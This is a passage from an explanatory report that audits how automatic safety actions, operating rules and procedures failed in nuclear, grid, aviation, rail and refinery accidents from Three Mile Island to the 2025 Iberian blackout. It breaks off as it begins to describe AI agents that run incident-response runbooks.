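The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared, and that their improper decisions and actions had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. The commission also considered the procedures that applied to this accident very confusing, and thought that a crew could read them as calling for the wrong actions.

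One procedure listed a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the relief valve's discharge pipe as a sign that the valve was open. Another called for closing a backup valve when the pipe reached 130 °F (54 °C). But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the crew had become used to high readings, and a hot pipe was no longer a useful sign that the valve was open.

*Three Mile Island* (1980), by the US Congress's investigative office (GAO), reviewed eight reports on the accident. It found that most investigators blamed a combination of causes, including inadequate emergency procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

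Derivan objects to the label "operator error" because about a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision eighteen months apart, and all of them believed it was right. This is good evidence that their training was at fault. He also believes that the official investigators deliberately avoided saying that the designer had misunderstood its own plant, partly because a lawsuit was coming. He offers no document to prove this, and he had a personal stake, since his own crew had stopped injection too. Training explains the decision to cut injection better than it explains the rest of the accident. The NRC's review group found that the Three Mile Island crew had failed to follow procedures that might have saved the core.

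Engineers could have exposed the mismatch with one accident calculation, by simulating a relief valve that stuck open and then cutting injection when the level reached the point at which a crew would act. According to Derivan, neither Babcock & Wilcox nor Westinghouse correctly understood a leak in this position. A document audit might also have found that the safety case relied on continuous injection while the crews' instructions told them to reduce it. Simulator trials would have been less useful if the simulator's programmers also believed that pressure and level fall together, because a crew could then have passed by doing the wrong thing.

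### Chernobyl 4

Operators of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl pressed its emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, during a turbine generator test. Three seconds later, emergency signals showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor had already exploded when the operating log entry for 01:24 recorded severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom of the core.

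Operators are supposed to be able to press a reactor's shutdown button without first diagnosing the problem, because stopping the chain reaction should help whatever is wrong. At Chernobyl, lowering the control rods could at first speed up the chain reaction because of their design.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which graphite slows the neutrons down and water carries the heat away. The water also absorbs some neutrons, which slightly weakens the chain reaction. Most control rods had a long section that absorbed neutrons, with a graphite section hanging beneath it. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water below it. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core grew stronger until the absorbing section arrived. Full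 insertion took nearly 20 seconds.

Engineers had measured this effect in 1983, when they started up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. A translated letter on the website Forgotten Chernobyl gives the results in units of β. A reactor with an excess of 1β runs away almost instantly. Lowering 24 emergency rods from the top added 0.03β at first, which on its own would double a reactor's power in roughly five minutes, slow enough to control. The letter also reports slightly smaller effects from individual rods at Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. The people responsible for the design could therefore have known that a shutdown might briefly add power, but the operators did not know this, according to World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

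The size of the effect depended on the state of the core. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated what a shutdown would do with different vertical distributions of neutrons. The rods reduced the chain reaction if the neutrons were concentrated in the middle of the core, but increased it if there were fewer in the middle than at the two ends. A substantial number of absorbers already in the core favoured the safe distribution.

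That night the core had very few control rods in it. The operators had struggled to raise the power for the test and withdrawn many rods to compensate for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. RBMK crews had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that, according to calculations made after the accident, the core had the equivalent of eight a little over a minute before the operators pressed the shutdown button. The operators may not have known that they were below the limit. They also seem to have believed that 15 rods were enough wherever they were in the core.

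Experts still disagree about what started the power surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes two explanations. In one, water began to boil at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed down, and the power rose because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. In the other, the shutdown started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed the role of the pumps in a reply in the same magazine and argued that the regulations allowed operation with the water so close to boiling. He wrote that if a reactor could explode in conditions that operators could not avoid, the only answer was to prohibit its operation. Dyatlov had been convicted over the accident, so he had reason to blame the design, but his argument about the regulations still deserves an answer.

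An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, because under either explanation the safety argument relied on a shutdown reducing power, and in this state a shutdown could increase it. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which updated the agency's first account, says that the size of the effect depended on the power distribution in the core and how the reactor was operating. Engineers therefore needed to calculate a shutdown from the worst state that operators could reach, including states that the rules forbade. The Ignalina measurements gave them a reason to do so. An audit of the 15-rod limit could have helped too. If the operating rules had explained that a shutdown might increase power when the rod count was low, operators would have had a much better reason to respect the limit.

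### Fukushima Daiichi 1

The first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that could work without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses and flows back down into the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tank holds enough water for about 8 hours, after which someone has to refill it. The steam line is normally open, and a valve keeps the return line closed. When the reactor's pressure gets too high, the valve opens and cooling begins.

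The condenser's pipes run outside the containment. If one broke, steam from the reactor would escape, carrying radioactive material with it and draining the water that covers the fuel. Engineers therefore added isolation logic that closed the valves in the pipes when it detected a break. The detection circuit could not detect a break without battery power, so the designers made loss of power trigger the same closing signal. This was reasonable if the power failure affected only that circuit, because the plant would still have other ways to cool the reactor.

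On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. According to an IAEA timeline, the main steam valves, which were designed to close on loss of power, closed within about two minutes. Alarms for a broken main steam pipe sounded around the same time, and Japan's nuclear regulator later attributed them to the power failure. The isolation condensers then started and cooled the reactor for a while.

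A procedure limited how fast the reactor could cool, so the crew used return valve 3A to turn one condenser on and off. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the emergency generators and battery power to the control room. Valve 3A happened to be closed at that moment. The isolation signal then went to the other valves.

The two valves inside the containment, 1A and 4A, needed mains or generator power to move. They lost that power at about the time they began to close, so they may have stopped partway. TEPCO, which ran the plant, could not tell how far they had closed. SCJ (2017), an account by members of the Science Council of Japan, estimates that the isolation valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

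Some battery power returned for a time, and the crew saw that valves 2A and 3A, outside the containment, were closed. They opened both at 18:18. Steam rose from the condenser, which meant it was removing some heat. The steam then stopped, and at 18:25 the crew closed 3A again. One explanation for the loss of steam was that the isolation signal had shut the valves inside the containment. The crew could not check the position of those valves, so even hours later they were acting on a guess about whether the condenser could work.

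*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, a book chapter, calls the closing logic "fail-dangerous" in this situation. That description is fair, but the logic was only part of the problem. Even without the isolation signal, somebody would have had to open valve 3A without normal power, and the condenser would have needed more water after some hours. The condenser was valuable because it could have given people time to bring pumps and electricity.

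A fairly simple exercise could have found the mismatch. An engineer lists every valve the plant needs for cooling, notes where each one goes when it loses each kind of power, and checks whether any cooling is left. The exercise has to include the order in which supplies fail, because the inner valves stay open if the power that moves them fails first, but the signal closes them if the battery power fails first. An accident calculation that assumed the batteries would keep working could not have shown this, nor could a simulator if instructors never switched the batteries off.

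### Davis-Besse in 1985

Davis-Besse had another serious event eight years after its relief valve stuck open. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of its two main feedwater pumps stopped while the plant was at 90 per cent power. The reactor shut down automatically. Then the main steam valves closed unnecessarily, which cut off the steam that drove the other pump. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50*, the company suspected that a pressure wave from the turbine's shutdown had made the steam generators' level readings swing wildly, and that the automatic system had registered this as low water.

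An operator saw that emergency feedwater would soon start automatically and decided to start it early. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) explains that he had been trained to do this whenever he expected an automatic trip. He had to start the pumps indirectly, by choosing a signal from five identical pairs of buttons near the floor on a back panel. He needed the pair for low water level but pressed the pair for low steam pressure.

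Low steam pressure is a sign of a broken steam pipe. The automatic system responds by isolating the steam generator connected to that pipe, because feeding that generator wastes water and overcools the reactor. The operator had signalled a break on both steam generators, so the system cut off feedwater to both.

The shift supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute. The NRC investigators concluded that the mistake would have had no significant consequences for safety if everything else had worked. But two valves did not reopen, and both emergency feedwater pumps had tripped because they were spinning too fast. Operators ran down through the plant, unlocking doors and a hatch, to fix the valves and pumps by hand. The steam generators had almost boiled dry before water reached them. The crew then stabilised the plant without major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity.

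The safety case required at least one steam generator to remove heat, but the isolation logic could isolate both. Engineers could have found this on paper by checking how the system would respond to two low-pressure signals at once. A walk-through at the panel might have shown how easily an operator could send both signals.

### Three ways in which the actions failed

At Three Mile Island, the crew treated a proxy reading as the quantity that mattered. The gauge was working, so redundant gauges would not have helped. This problem calls for a different kind of measurement, such as the combination of temperature and pressure in Dunn's rule. The 15-rod limit at Chernobyl had the same weakness, because it was a poor guide to whether a shutdown would work. At Fukushima, the isolation logic could not distinguish a circuit without power from a broken pipe. For every reading that triggers an action,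 an auditor should ask which faults could produce that reading while the plant needed the opposite response.

Shutting down the Chernobyl reactor was safe in most states and harmful in one. Similarly, cutting injection when the pressuriser level was high made sense if the circuit was full but was dangerous if the coolant was boiling. Experience is a bad guide to such actions because each success makes people more confident without testing the exceptional state. Engineers can make the action safe in every state, or they can keep the plant out of the dangerous one. The second approach needs more than a written limit. The Chernobyl operators may not have known that they had broken theirs, so an automatic block or a clear display would have been much stronger protection.

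At Fukushima, the valves' default position was closed, which protected the containment but stopped the cooling. Davis-Besse's isolation logic also protected one function by removing another, though an operator's mistake triggered it. Calling a valve "fail-safe" hides this trade-off unless someone also specifies which danger the valve protects against.

Designers can at least compare the dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once in 10 million years a plant loses control power while a condenser pipe is broken, and once in 100,000 years it loses control power while the condenser is its only cooling. Closing the valves then protects against an event that is 100 times rarer than the one it worsens. Frequency alone doesn't settle the choice, because a broken pipe outside the containment might release far more radioactivity. A designer could also make the valves stay where they are when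 power fails, but then a broken pipe would keep leaking until somebody closed them by hand. Whichever default the designer picks, the emergency procedure should tell the crew how to reverse it without electricity.

### How often these actions help

Defenders of automatic actions and prompt procedures argue that they succeed far more often than they cause harm, though these events could make them seem dangerous. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* says that plants around the United States had "repeatedly" survived multiple failures and errors without direct harm to the public. That claim covers whole plants, including their spare equipment and strong buildings, so it is only indirect evidence for any particular action.

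A more direct example occurred at Davis-Besse in January 1985, five months before the plant's feedwater failure. NRC's *Precursor Description and Analysis* describes how the water level in a steam generator fell during a low-power test. The same automatic system that would cause trouble in June shut down the reactor and isolated the main feedwater, and emergency feedwater started. One of the two emergency pumps then became unavailable, but no serious accident followed.

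Automatic actions also helped greatly during the accidents. The reactors at Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Davis-Besse all shut down automatically, which left the crews with only decay heat to remove. Emergency injection at Three Mile Island started when it should have, and it would probably have prevented the accident if the crew had left it running. A crew can therefore cause harm by overriding an automatic action, and a general rule that people should wait for a diagnosis before letting equipment act would make plants less safe.

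None of this gives a success rate. To calculate one, an analyst would need a record of every time the action occurred, whether the plant needed it, and what would probably have happened without it. Accident reports are a very unrepresentative sample of those occasions, because investigators write them after something has gone badly. The effect of this selection can be enormous. Here is an invented example for one kind of automatic action across many plants:

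| | Helped or did no harm | Made things worse | Share made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time the action occurred | 1,990 | 10 | 0.5 per cent |
| Times covered by a full investigation report | 12 | 8 | 40 per cent |

Someone who read all 20 reports would think the action was 80 times more likely to do harm than it was. The NRC's precursor reports reduce this bias by including events that could have led to core damage but did not, though they still leave out most of the occasions when everything worked.

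Selection bias matters less when the question is whether a safety case contains a false claim. If the case depends on shutdown reducing power in every state the reactor can reach, a single state in which shutdown raises power refutes it. Two thousand successful shutdowns with many rods in the core would be almost no evidence about a shutdown with only eight.

Counts of successes can also mislead. Davis-Besse's crew stopped injection in 1977 and the plant was undamaged, so a tally of outcomes would have counted the crew's rule as a success. Dunn examined how the circuit lost water during the event and concluded that the same action at full power could uncover the core.

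## Accidents in aviation, rail, oil refining and power grids

Few industries write safety cases as detailed as those for reactors, but most make similar claims. An aircraft maker assesses what would happen if each control system failed, a refinery company analyses the hazards of each process, and a grid operator checks that its network would survive the loss of any single plant or line. All three rely on people or equipment to act before anyone has found the cause of a problem. In the four accidents below, a claim of this kind was wrong, or nobody had examined it. Like the reactor accidents, these cases over-represent actions that went badly, so they cannot show how often such actions fail.

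### Voltage and frequency in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

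Frequency is the number of cycles an alternating current completes each second, normally about 50 hertz across the interconnected European grid. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. A frequency disturbance therefore spreads across the whole grid, while a voltage problem stays mostly local, according to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026).

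Engineers control voltage mainly through reactive power. This is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

A transmission line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line produces 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 100 at full load. At half the current it absorbs only 25, leaving a surplus of 75. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage, which matters for almost everything that happened on 28 April.

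### The protocol for damping oscillations

In the half hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth in two episodes. The first began at 12:03, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds, and the second at 12:19, with a swing about every five seconds. Large swings can pull parts of a grid out of step, so the French and Spanish operators had a shared protocol for damping them.

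The operators applied the protocol, and the oscillations died away. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that they connected 11 transmission lines in Spain and reduced exports to France. They also changed the way a direct-current link between the two countries was controlled. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, draw on the panel's full report to explain how measures of this kind affect voltage:

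| Measure | Why it can raise the voltage or weaken control of it |
|---|---|
| Connect more lines | Each extra line produces reactive power |
| Reduce exports | Lines carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power |
| Set the direct-current link to a fixed power | In this mode the link does not help to control the voltage |

The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low at times during the oscillations. Reconnecting them would have lowered the voltage. Only about 58 per cent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

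ENTSO-E emphasises that the protocol left the voltage within its operating range. At 12:32:00 the main 400-kilovolt (kV) Spanish network was below 420 kV, without notable oscillations. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. But the panel found too little margin between the Spanish limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect themselves. The voltage could therefore pass a check against the limit even when a small further rise would make plants disconnect.

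This is the first of the four failure patterns, in which a response to one hazard increases another. The protocol was a good response to oscillations. To audit such a protocol, engineers should calculate how much voltage margin each measure uses, add up the effects, and decide who restores the margin once the oscillations stop. The last step is easy to miss, because a crew that has just resolved one emergency may not realise that its measures have left the grid closer to another.

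### The overvoltage cascade

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. Modern Power Systems gives a detailed sequence from the panel's factual report of October 2025, and the final report adds some of the figures:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
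| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

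Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a typical setting, the early 500-megawatt fall in output would have removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection then disconnected them as well.

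That protection is also an automatic action. It shields a plant's equipment from high voltage, but when the plant is absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage on the rest of the grid. In Granada, the protection measured the voltage on the 220 kV side of the transformer, while the main network on the other side was at 417.9 kV, well within its limit. An operator watching the main network would have seen little reason for the plants to disconnect.

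Operators still had reactors in reserve but had to connect them by hand. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only automatic control could have limited the voltage rise, according to *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026). The paper's simulations assume that a manually switched reactor takes effect 30 seconds after the event. The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds after the Granada transformer, so on that assumption a reactor switched in response to the transformer's disconnection would have taken effect 11 seconds after the plants disconnected.

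Automatic controls must pass the same test against the plants' protection. Albustami and colleagues simulated 108 disturbances on four model grids, one of which reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. When the protection waited at least 0.16 seconds before disconnecting a plant, fast controls could prevent every disconnection in the two seconds studied. When it waited no more than 20 milliseconds, the response time of the quickest control, some plants disconnected whatever the controls did. Only a measure taken beforehand, such as a longer delay in the protection, could keep those plants connected.

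The voltage rise was also too brief to count as a violation on the official scale for grid incidents, which counts one only after 30 seconds. According to a passage from the panel's report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. An auditor who searched past incident records for voltage violations would therefore miss this rise, even though it lasted long enough to black out Spain and Portugal.

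### Whether load shedding raised the voltage further

Load shedding automatically protects a grid when generation falls short. If the frequency drops too far, relays disconnect large pumps and then blocks of customers, so that demand matches the remaining generation. According to Carbon Brief, the load-shedding plans in Spain and Portugal activated as the frequency fell to 48 hertz.

Both plans activated but could not stop the collapse. The frequency was falling because high voltage was driving plants off the grid, and shedding load did nothing to lower the voltage. It may have done harm, because when fewer customers draw power, the lines carry less current and absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage.

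PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* quotes the view of Spain's ecological transition ministry that load shedding may have contributed to the voltage rise by unloading the lines further. Albustami and Taha likewise list the disconnection of load and pumps among the changes that raised the voltage in the final minute. They cite the panel's finding that shedding on the transmission grid operated correctly, but that overvoltages were already widespread before and during it. In one of Albustami and colleagues' simulations, disconnecting a load on a small model grid made one plant disconnect, and nine more followed.

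Load shedding therefore probably added to the overvoltage, but how much it added is uncertain because generators were disconnecting in the same few seconds. It did not start the cascade, since the voltage had already passed 435 kV by 12:33:18, a second before shedding began. The grid would probably have collapsed even without load shedding.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that the defence systems activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. Testing whether the relays disconnect the right customers at the right frequency would not have revealed the problem, because the flaw was in the plan's assumption about why frequency falls.

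ENTSO-E recommends modernising defence plans to account for fast voltage variations. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel also wants grid operators to examine automatic activation of reactive equipment, because substantial reactor capacity had been available but unused. Connecting reactors automatically when the voltage rose would avoid the delay of manual switching, but designers would have to check how the system behaved during oscillations. Operators had disconnected reactors on 28 April because the voltage was too low, and an automatic system that reconnected them during the next upward swing could deepen the following dip.

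### The dispute over the blackout

The expert panel did not assign liability, and the parties have interpreted its findings differently. In June 2025 Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, blamed both planning mistakes by Red Eléctrica and improper disconnections by power companies (Argus Media, *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout*, 2025). Red Eléctrica (2026) responded to the panel's final report by saying that it "did not fail".

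Red Eléctrica's best argument is about conventional power stations, which are supposed to adjust their reactive power to help control the voltage. The panel found that some had deviated from this requirement, although it left open whether they had exemptions. Red Eléctrica says that when panel members from outside the company simulated these stations absorbing more reactive power, there was no blackout. ENTSO-E adds that the requirement did not specify how quickly a station had to respond, so even full compliance would not have guaranteed a fast enough response in the final seconds.

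Red Eléctrica also argues that it only had to keep the grid secure against any single failure, whereas at least nine plants disconnected incorrectly within a minute. This is less convincing, because the failures were not independent. Each one raised the voltage for the next. The usual check for single failures does not consider the plants' own overvoltage protection, as Albustami and Taha point out, so it can pass a grid in which the first failure would cause the second.

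Red Eléctrica adds that the network voltage was within its limit when the plants disconnected. That was clearly true in Granada. Near Badajoz, the network was at 435.4 kV, slightly over the limit, when the first line disconnected, though the reading may already include the effect of the disconnection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its assumption about pilots

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

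The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which made it less stable in certain situations. Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it was not too high.

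Boeing's safety assessment had considered an unwanted command from MCAS and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act at once. According to Flying, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the motor that adjusts the tail keeps running by itself. Pilots already had a procedure that told them to switch off the motor, so Boeing omitted specific training on MCAS.

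In reactor terminology, this was an event-based procedure, and the assessment assumed that the pilots would identify the event almost immediately. Engineers require less reliability from a system when they expect pilots to correct its failures easily, so too much optimism about pilots can lead engineers to accept a design that relies on a single sensor.

### What the crews faced

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the Ethiopian crew's cockpit while MCAS repeatedly moved the tail to force the nose down. The false sensor reading had several effects at once, including a warning of an imminent stall. MCAS also worked in bursts, so it looked less like a motor running continuously.

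The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in both foreign investigations and published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the correct procedure (quoted in Aerospace America). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had assumed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

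The procedure worked the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew in the same aircraft met the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. This supports Boeing's view that pilots had a way to stop MCAS, but the safety assessment also depended on an ordinary crew finding it in time, which this flight does not establish. One success and two fatal failures are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to reject a claim that pilots will reliably recognise the fault at once.

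This is the second failure pattern, a safety case that counts on quick human correction. The NTSB traced part of the problem to FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume pilots would respond quickly without clearly telling them to consider the effect of several alerts at once. Boeing could therefore follow the guidance and still reach a wrong conclusion. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts more of the blame on Boeing, saying the company rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS and planned to downplay the system.

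### The 2019 recommendations and their outcome

On 26 September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, A-19-10 to A-19-16, with a covering letter (NTSB, 2019). The most direct was that, before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing's assessment of the aircraft should consider how all possible cockpit alerts affect the way pilots recognise and respond to a fault. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not done this the first time. The NTSB also wanted better methods for testing assumptions about pilots in general, and a review of other aircraft that the FAA might have approved on the same basis.

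Test pilots are highly experienced and, like reactor crews in a simulator, expect a fault. Such tests should therefore include ordinary airline pilots, a point also made in HeraldNet's report on the recommendations. The tests should also reproduce the whole fault, because pilots face a much easier problem if engineers make the tail move but leave out the false stall warning.

The FAA at first said only that it would review the recommendations, and Boeing promised to work with the agency. The aircraft returned to service in the United States after the FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the reading became too high. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator.

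The changes to MCAS made the aircraft less dependent on pilots reacting quickly, which is a more reliable remedy than asking them to react faster. This matches ONR's preference for engineered measures over human ones. But the changes did not solve the wider problem for other aircraft, whose safety assessments might still rely on a pilot to find one fault among many alarms.

### The Channel Tunnel fire

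On the evening of 18 November 1996, staff saw a fire on a freight shuttle as it entered the Channel Tunnel from France. The train carried lorries on open-sided wagons and 31 passengers, mostly lorry drivers, in a separate coach. Three crew members were also on board.

Eurotunnel, which ran the tunnel, had a standing rule that a shuttle on fire should continue its journey so that firefighters could deal with the blaze in the open, according to Commercial Motor. The rule made sense because a tunnel traps heat and smoke, and a moving train would soon be out. But during the journey a warning in the cab indicated a fault that might derail the train, and the rule for that warning was to stop. The train stopped about 19 kilometres from the French entrance, according to *An analysis of the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire*.

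Here two standing rules conflicted, which is the third failure pattern. Each rule was reasonable for the hazard it covered, but the driver could not follow both and had to deal with the conflict while the train was burning.

A fire can damage a train and its sensors, so a fire and a derailment warning can coincide more often than they would by chance. Eurotunnel had estimated one fire on a freight shuttle in transit about every 20 years, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1996). Suppose, with an invented figure, that one journey in 1,000 produces a derailment warning. If fires and warnings were independent, both would occur on the same journey only once in 20,000 years. If instead one burning train in five sets off the warning, the conflict arises once in 100 years, which is often enough to need a rule.

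The estimate for fires also looks too low. TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations* (2016) mentions major fires in 1996 and 2008 and a smaller one in 2006, all within about 14 years of the tunnel's opening.

An auditor can find this kind of conflict without a fire test by listing every rule that requires a driver to stop and every rule that requires a driver to keep going, then checking which takes priority when both apply. Ten rules of one kind and three of the other make only 30 pairs. The auditor should look most closely at pairs in which one hazard can trigger the warning for the other.

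In a May 1997 report, the Channel Tunnel Safety Authority, the British and French regulator, severely criticised the staff's response. Emergency instructions were "forgotten, incorrectly applied, applied too late or applied in the wrong order", according to a passage quoted by The Independent. The Authority blamed complicated procedures and inadequate training. Better training would have helped staff remember instructions, but it could not have helped a driver obey two incompatible rules. Simpler procedures would have made that conflict easier to see.

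According to Business Insurance's *MORE FALLOUT FROM FIRE* (1997), Eurotunnel accepted "the main thrust" of the report and said it had already implemented most of the Authority's recommendations. Hope notes in Railway Gazette that the company's own inquiry put more emphasis on nobody having been seriously injured. That was slightly generous, because a minister said the day after the fire that eight people had gone to hospital, two of them in a serious condition, though not in danger and expected to leave the same day (Hansard, 1996). The insured damage exceeded £200 million, and the Authority thought a better response could have reduced it.

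After the fire, moving the lorry drivers to a place of safety became a higher priority than getting the burning train out of the tunnel. By 2010 Eurotunnel had also completed four fire-suppression stations inside the tunnel, each able to hold a whole shuttle and smother a fire with a fine water mist. The stations give train drivers a planned place to stop, which removes much of the conflict between these two aims. A train may still have to stop before it reaches a station, so the procedures still need a clear order of priority.

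### The Torrance refinery explosion

On 12 February 2015, staff at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, stopped a fluid catalytic cracker because of an equipment problem. The unit uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The catalyst circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a second vessel, where air burns off the carbon that has collected on it. The air and hydrocarbons must be kept apart because a mixture of them can explode.

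The staff put the unit into "Safe Park", an idle mode short of a complete shutdown. According to ISHN, steam flowed into the reactor in this mode to hold the hydrocarbons back. A closed valve in the catalyst line was also supposed to keep the two sides apart.

Six days later, workers prepared to isolate equipment for maintenance. The CSB, the American board that investigates chemical accidents, found that these preparations changed the pressure in the unit. Hydrocarbons flowed backwards into the air side and reached an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with electrically charged plates. The plates spark in normal operation, and the mixture exploded. The explosion injured four workers and put the unit out of service for over a year, according to *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery FCC ESP Explosion* (2017).

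The fourth failure pattern is a safe state that nobody has analysed. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) lists the lack of safe operating limits and an operating procedure among its key issues. ExxonMobil had no procedure for running the unit in its safe state, called Safe Park, and had not decided in advance which conditions there would require a full shutdown. Staff who saw the pressure change therefore had no agreed pressure at which to stop work.

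The catalyst valve shows why an auditor has to check equipment separately for each mode. ExxonMobil had classified it as safety-critical for normal operation. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* found that the valve could not keep air and hydrocarbons apart in Safe Park. It had also worn badly because the company had run it beyond its predicted safe life. An auditor who read only the equipment register would have seen the correct classification and might have assumed that the valve protected the unit in every mode.

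For the maintenance, ExxonMobil also reused an earlier approved departure from its normal procedure without adequately analysing the hazards of the unit's current condition. Before relying on an old approval, staff have to compare the conditions it covered with the present ones, including the state of the valves and what the steam is supposed to hold back.

Stopping in an intermediate state is often sensible, since a full shutdown takes time and creates its own hazards. But a procedure that ends with "place the unit in standby" needs an analysis of standby that limits how long it can last and lists the work allowed during it. At Torrance, the unit had been in Safe Park for six days when workers prepared for the maintenance, and ExxonMobil had no operating procedure for that mode to set such limits.

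The explosion could have been far worse, because a large piece of debris narrowly missed a tank holding tens of thousands of pounds of modified hydrofluoric acid, which can seriously injure or kill people who inhale it (AIHA, 2017). ExxonMobil and the CSB disagreed over access to information about this near miss. ISHN reports that at one stage ExxonMobil had not answered, or had only partly answered, 49 per cent of the CSB's subpoena requests. The missing documents concerned the safeguards against an acid release. Their absence makes it harder to judge what a hit on the tank would have done, but does little to weaken the CSB's account of how the explosion happened.

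The CSB recommended that ExxonMobil write procedures for every operating mode of these units, including standby, at all its American refineries. It also recommended checking that each safety-critical device works in every mode (CSB). The CSB closed the recommendation on procedures as acceptably completed in January 2021 (CSB, 2021). ExxonMobil had sold Torrance, where the explosion happened, in July 2016, so the closure is evidence only about the refineries the company still owned.

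## Trials and incidents of AI agents that carry out runbooks

Online services break often, and many of their alarms need a response within minutes. An on-call engineer used to respond by opening the runbook, looking at graphs and trying to restore the service. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should answer every alarm first and page a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this use of agents to automating a control system, since operating a service means taking actions that keep it healthy. On that view, a runbook agent is comparable to a power plant's automatic actions, although an AI model is far more complex than a relay.

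### From alert to handover

A runbook agent consists of a language model and a program that connects it to tools. The program passes the alert to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. The model can then request more calls, until it finishes or reaches a limit. Some tools only read data, such as error logs. Others change the live service, for example by restarting a server or restoring an older version of the software.

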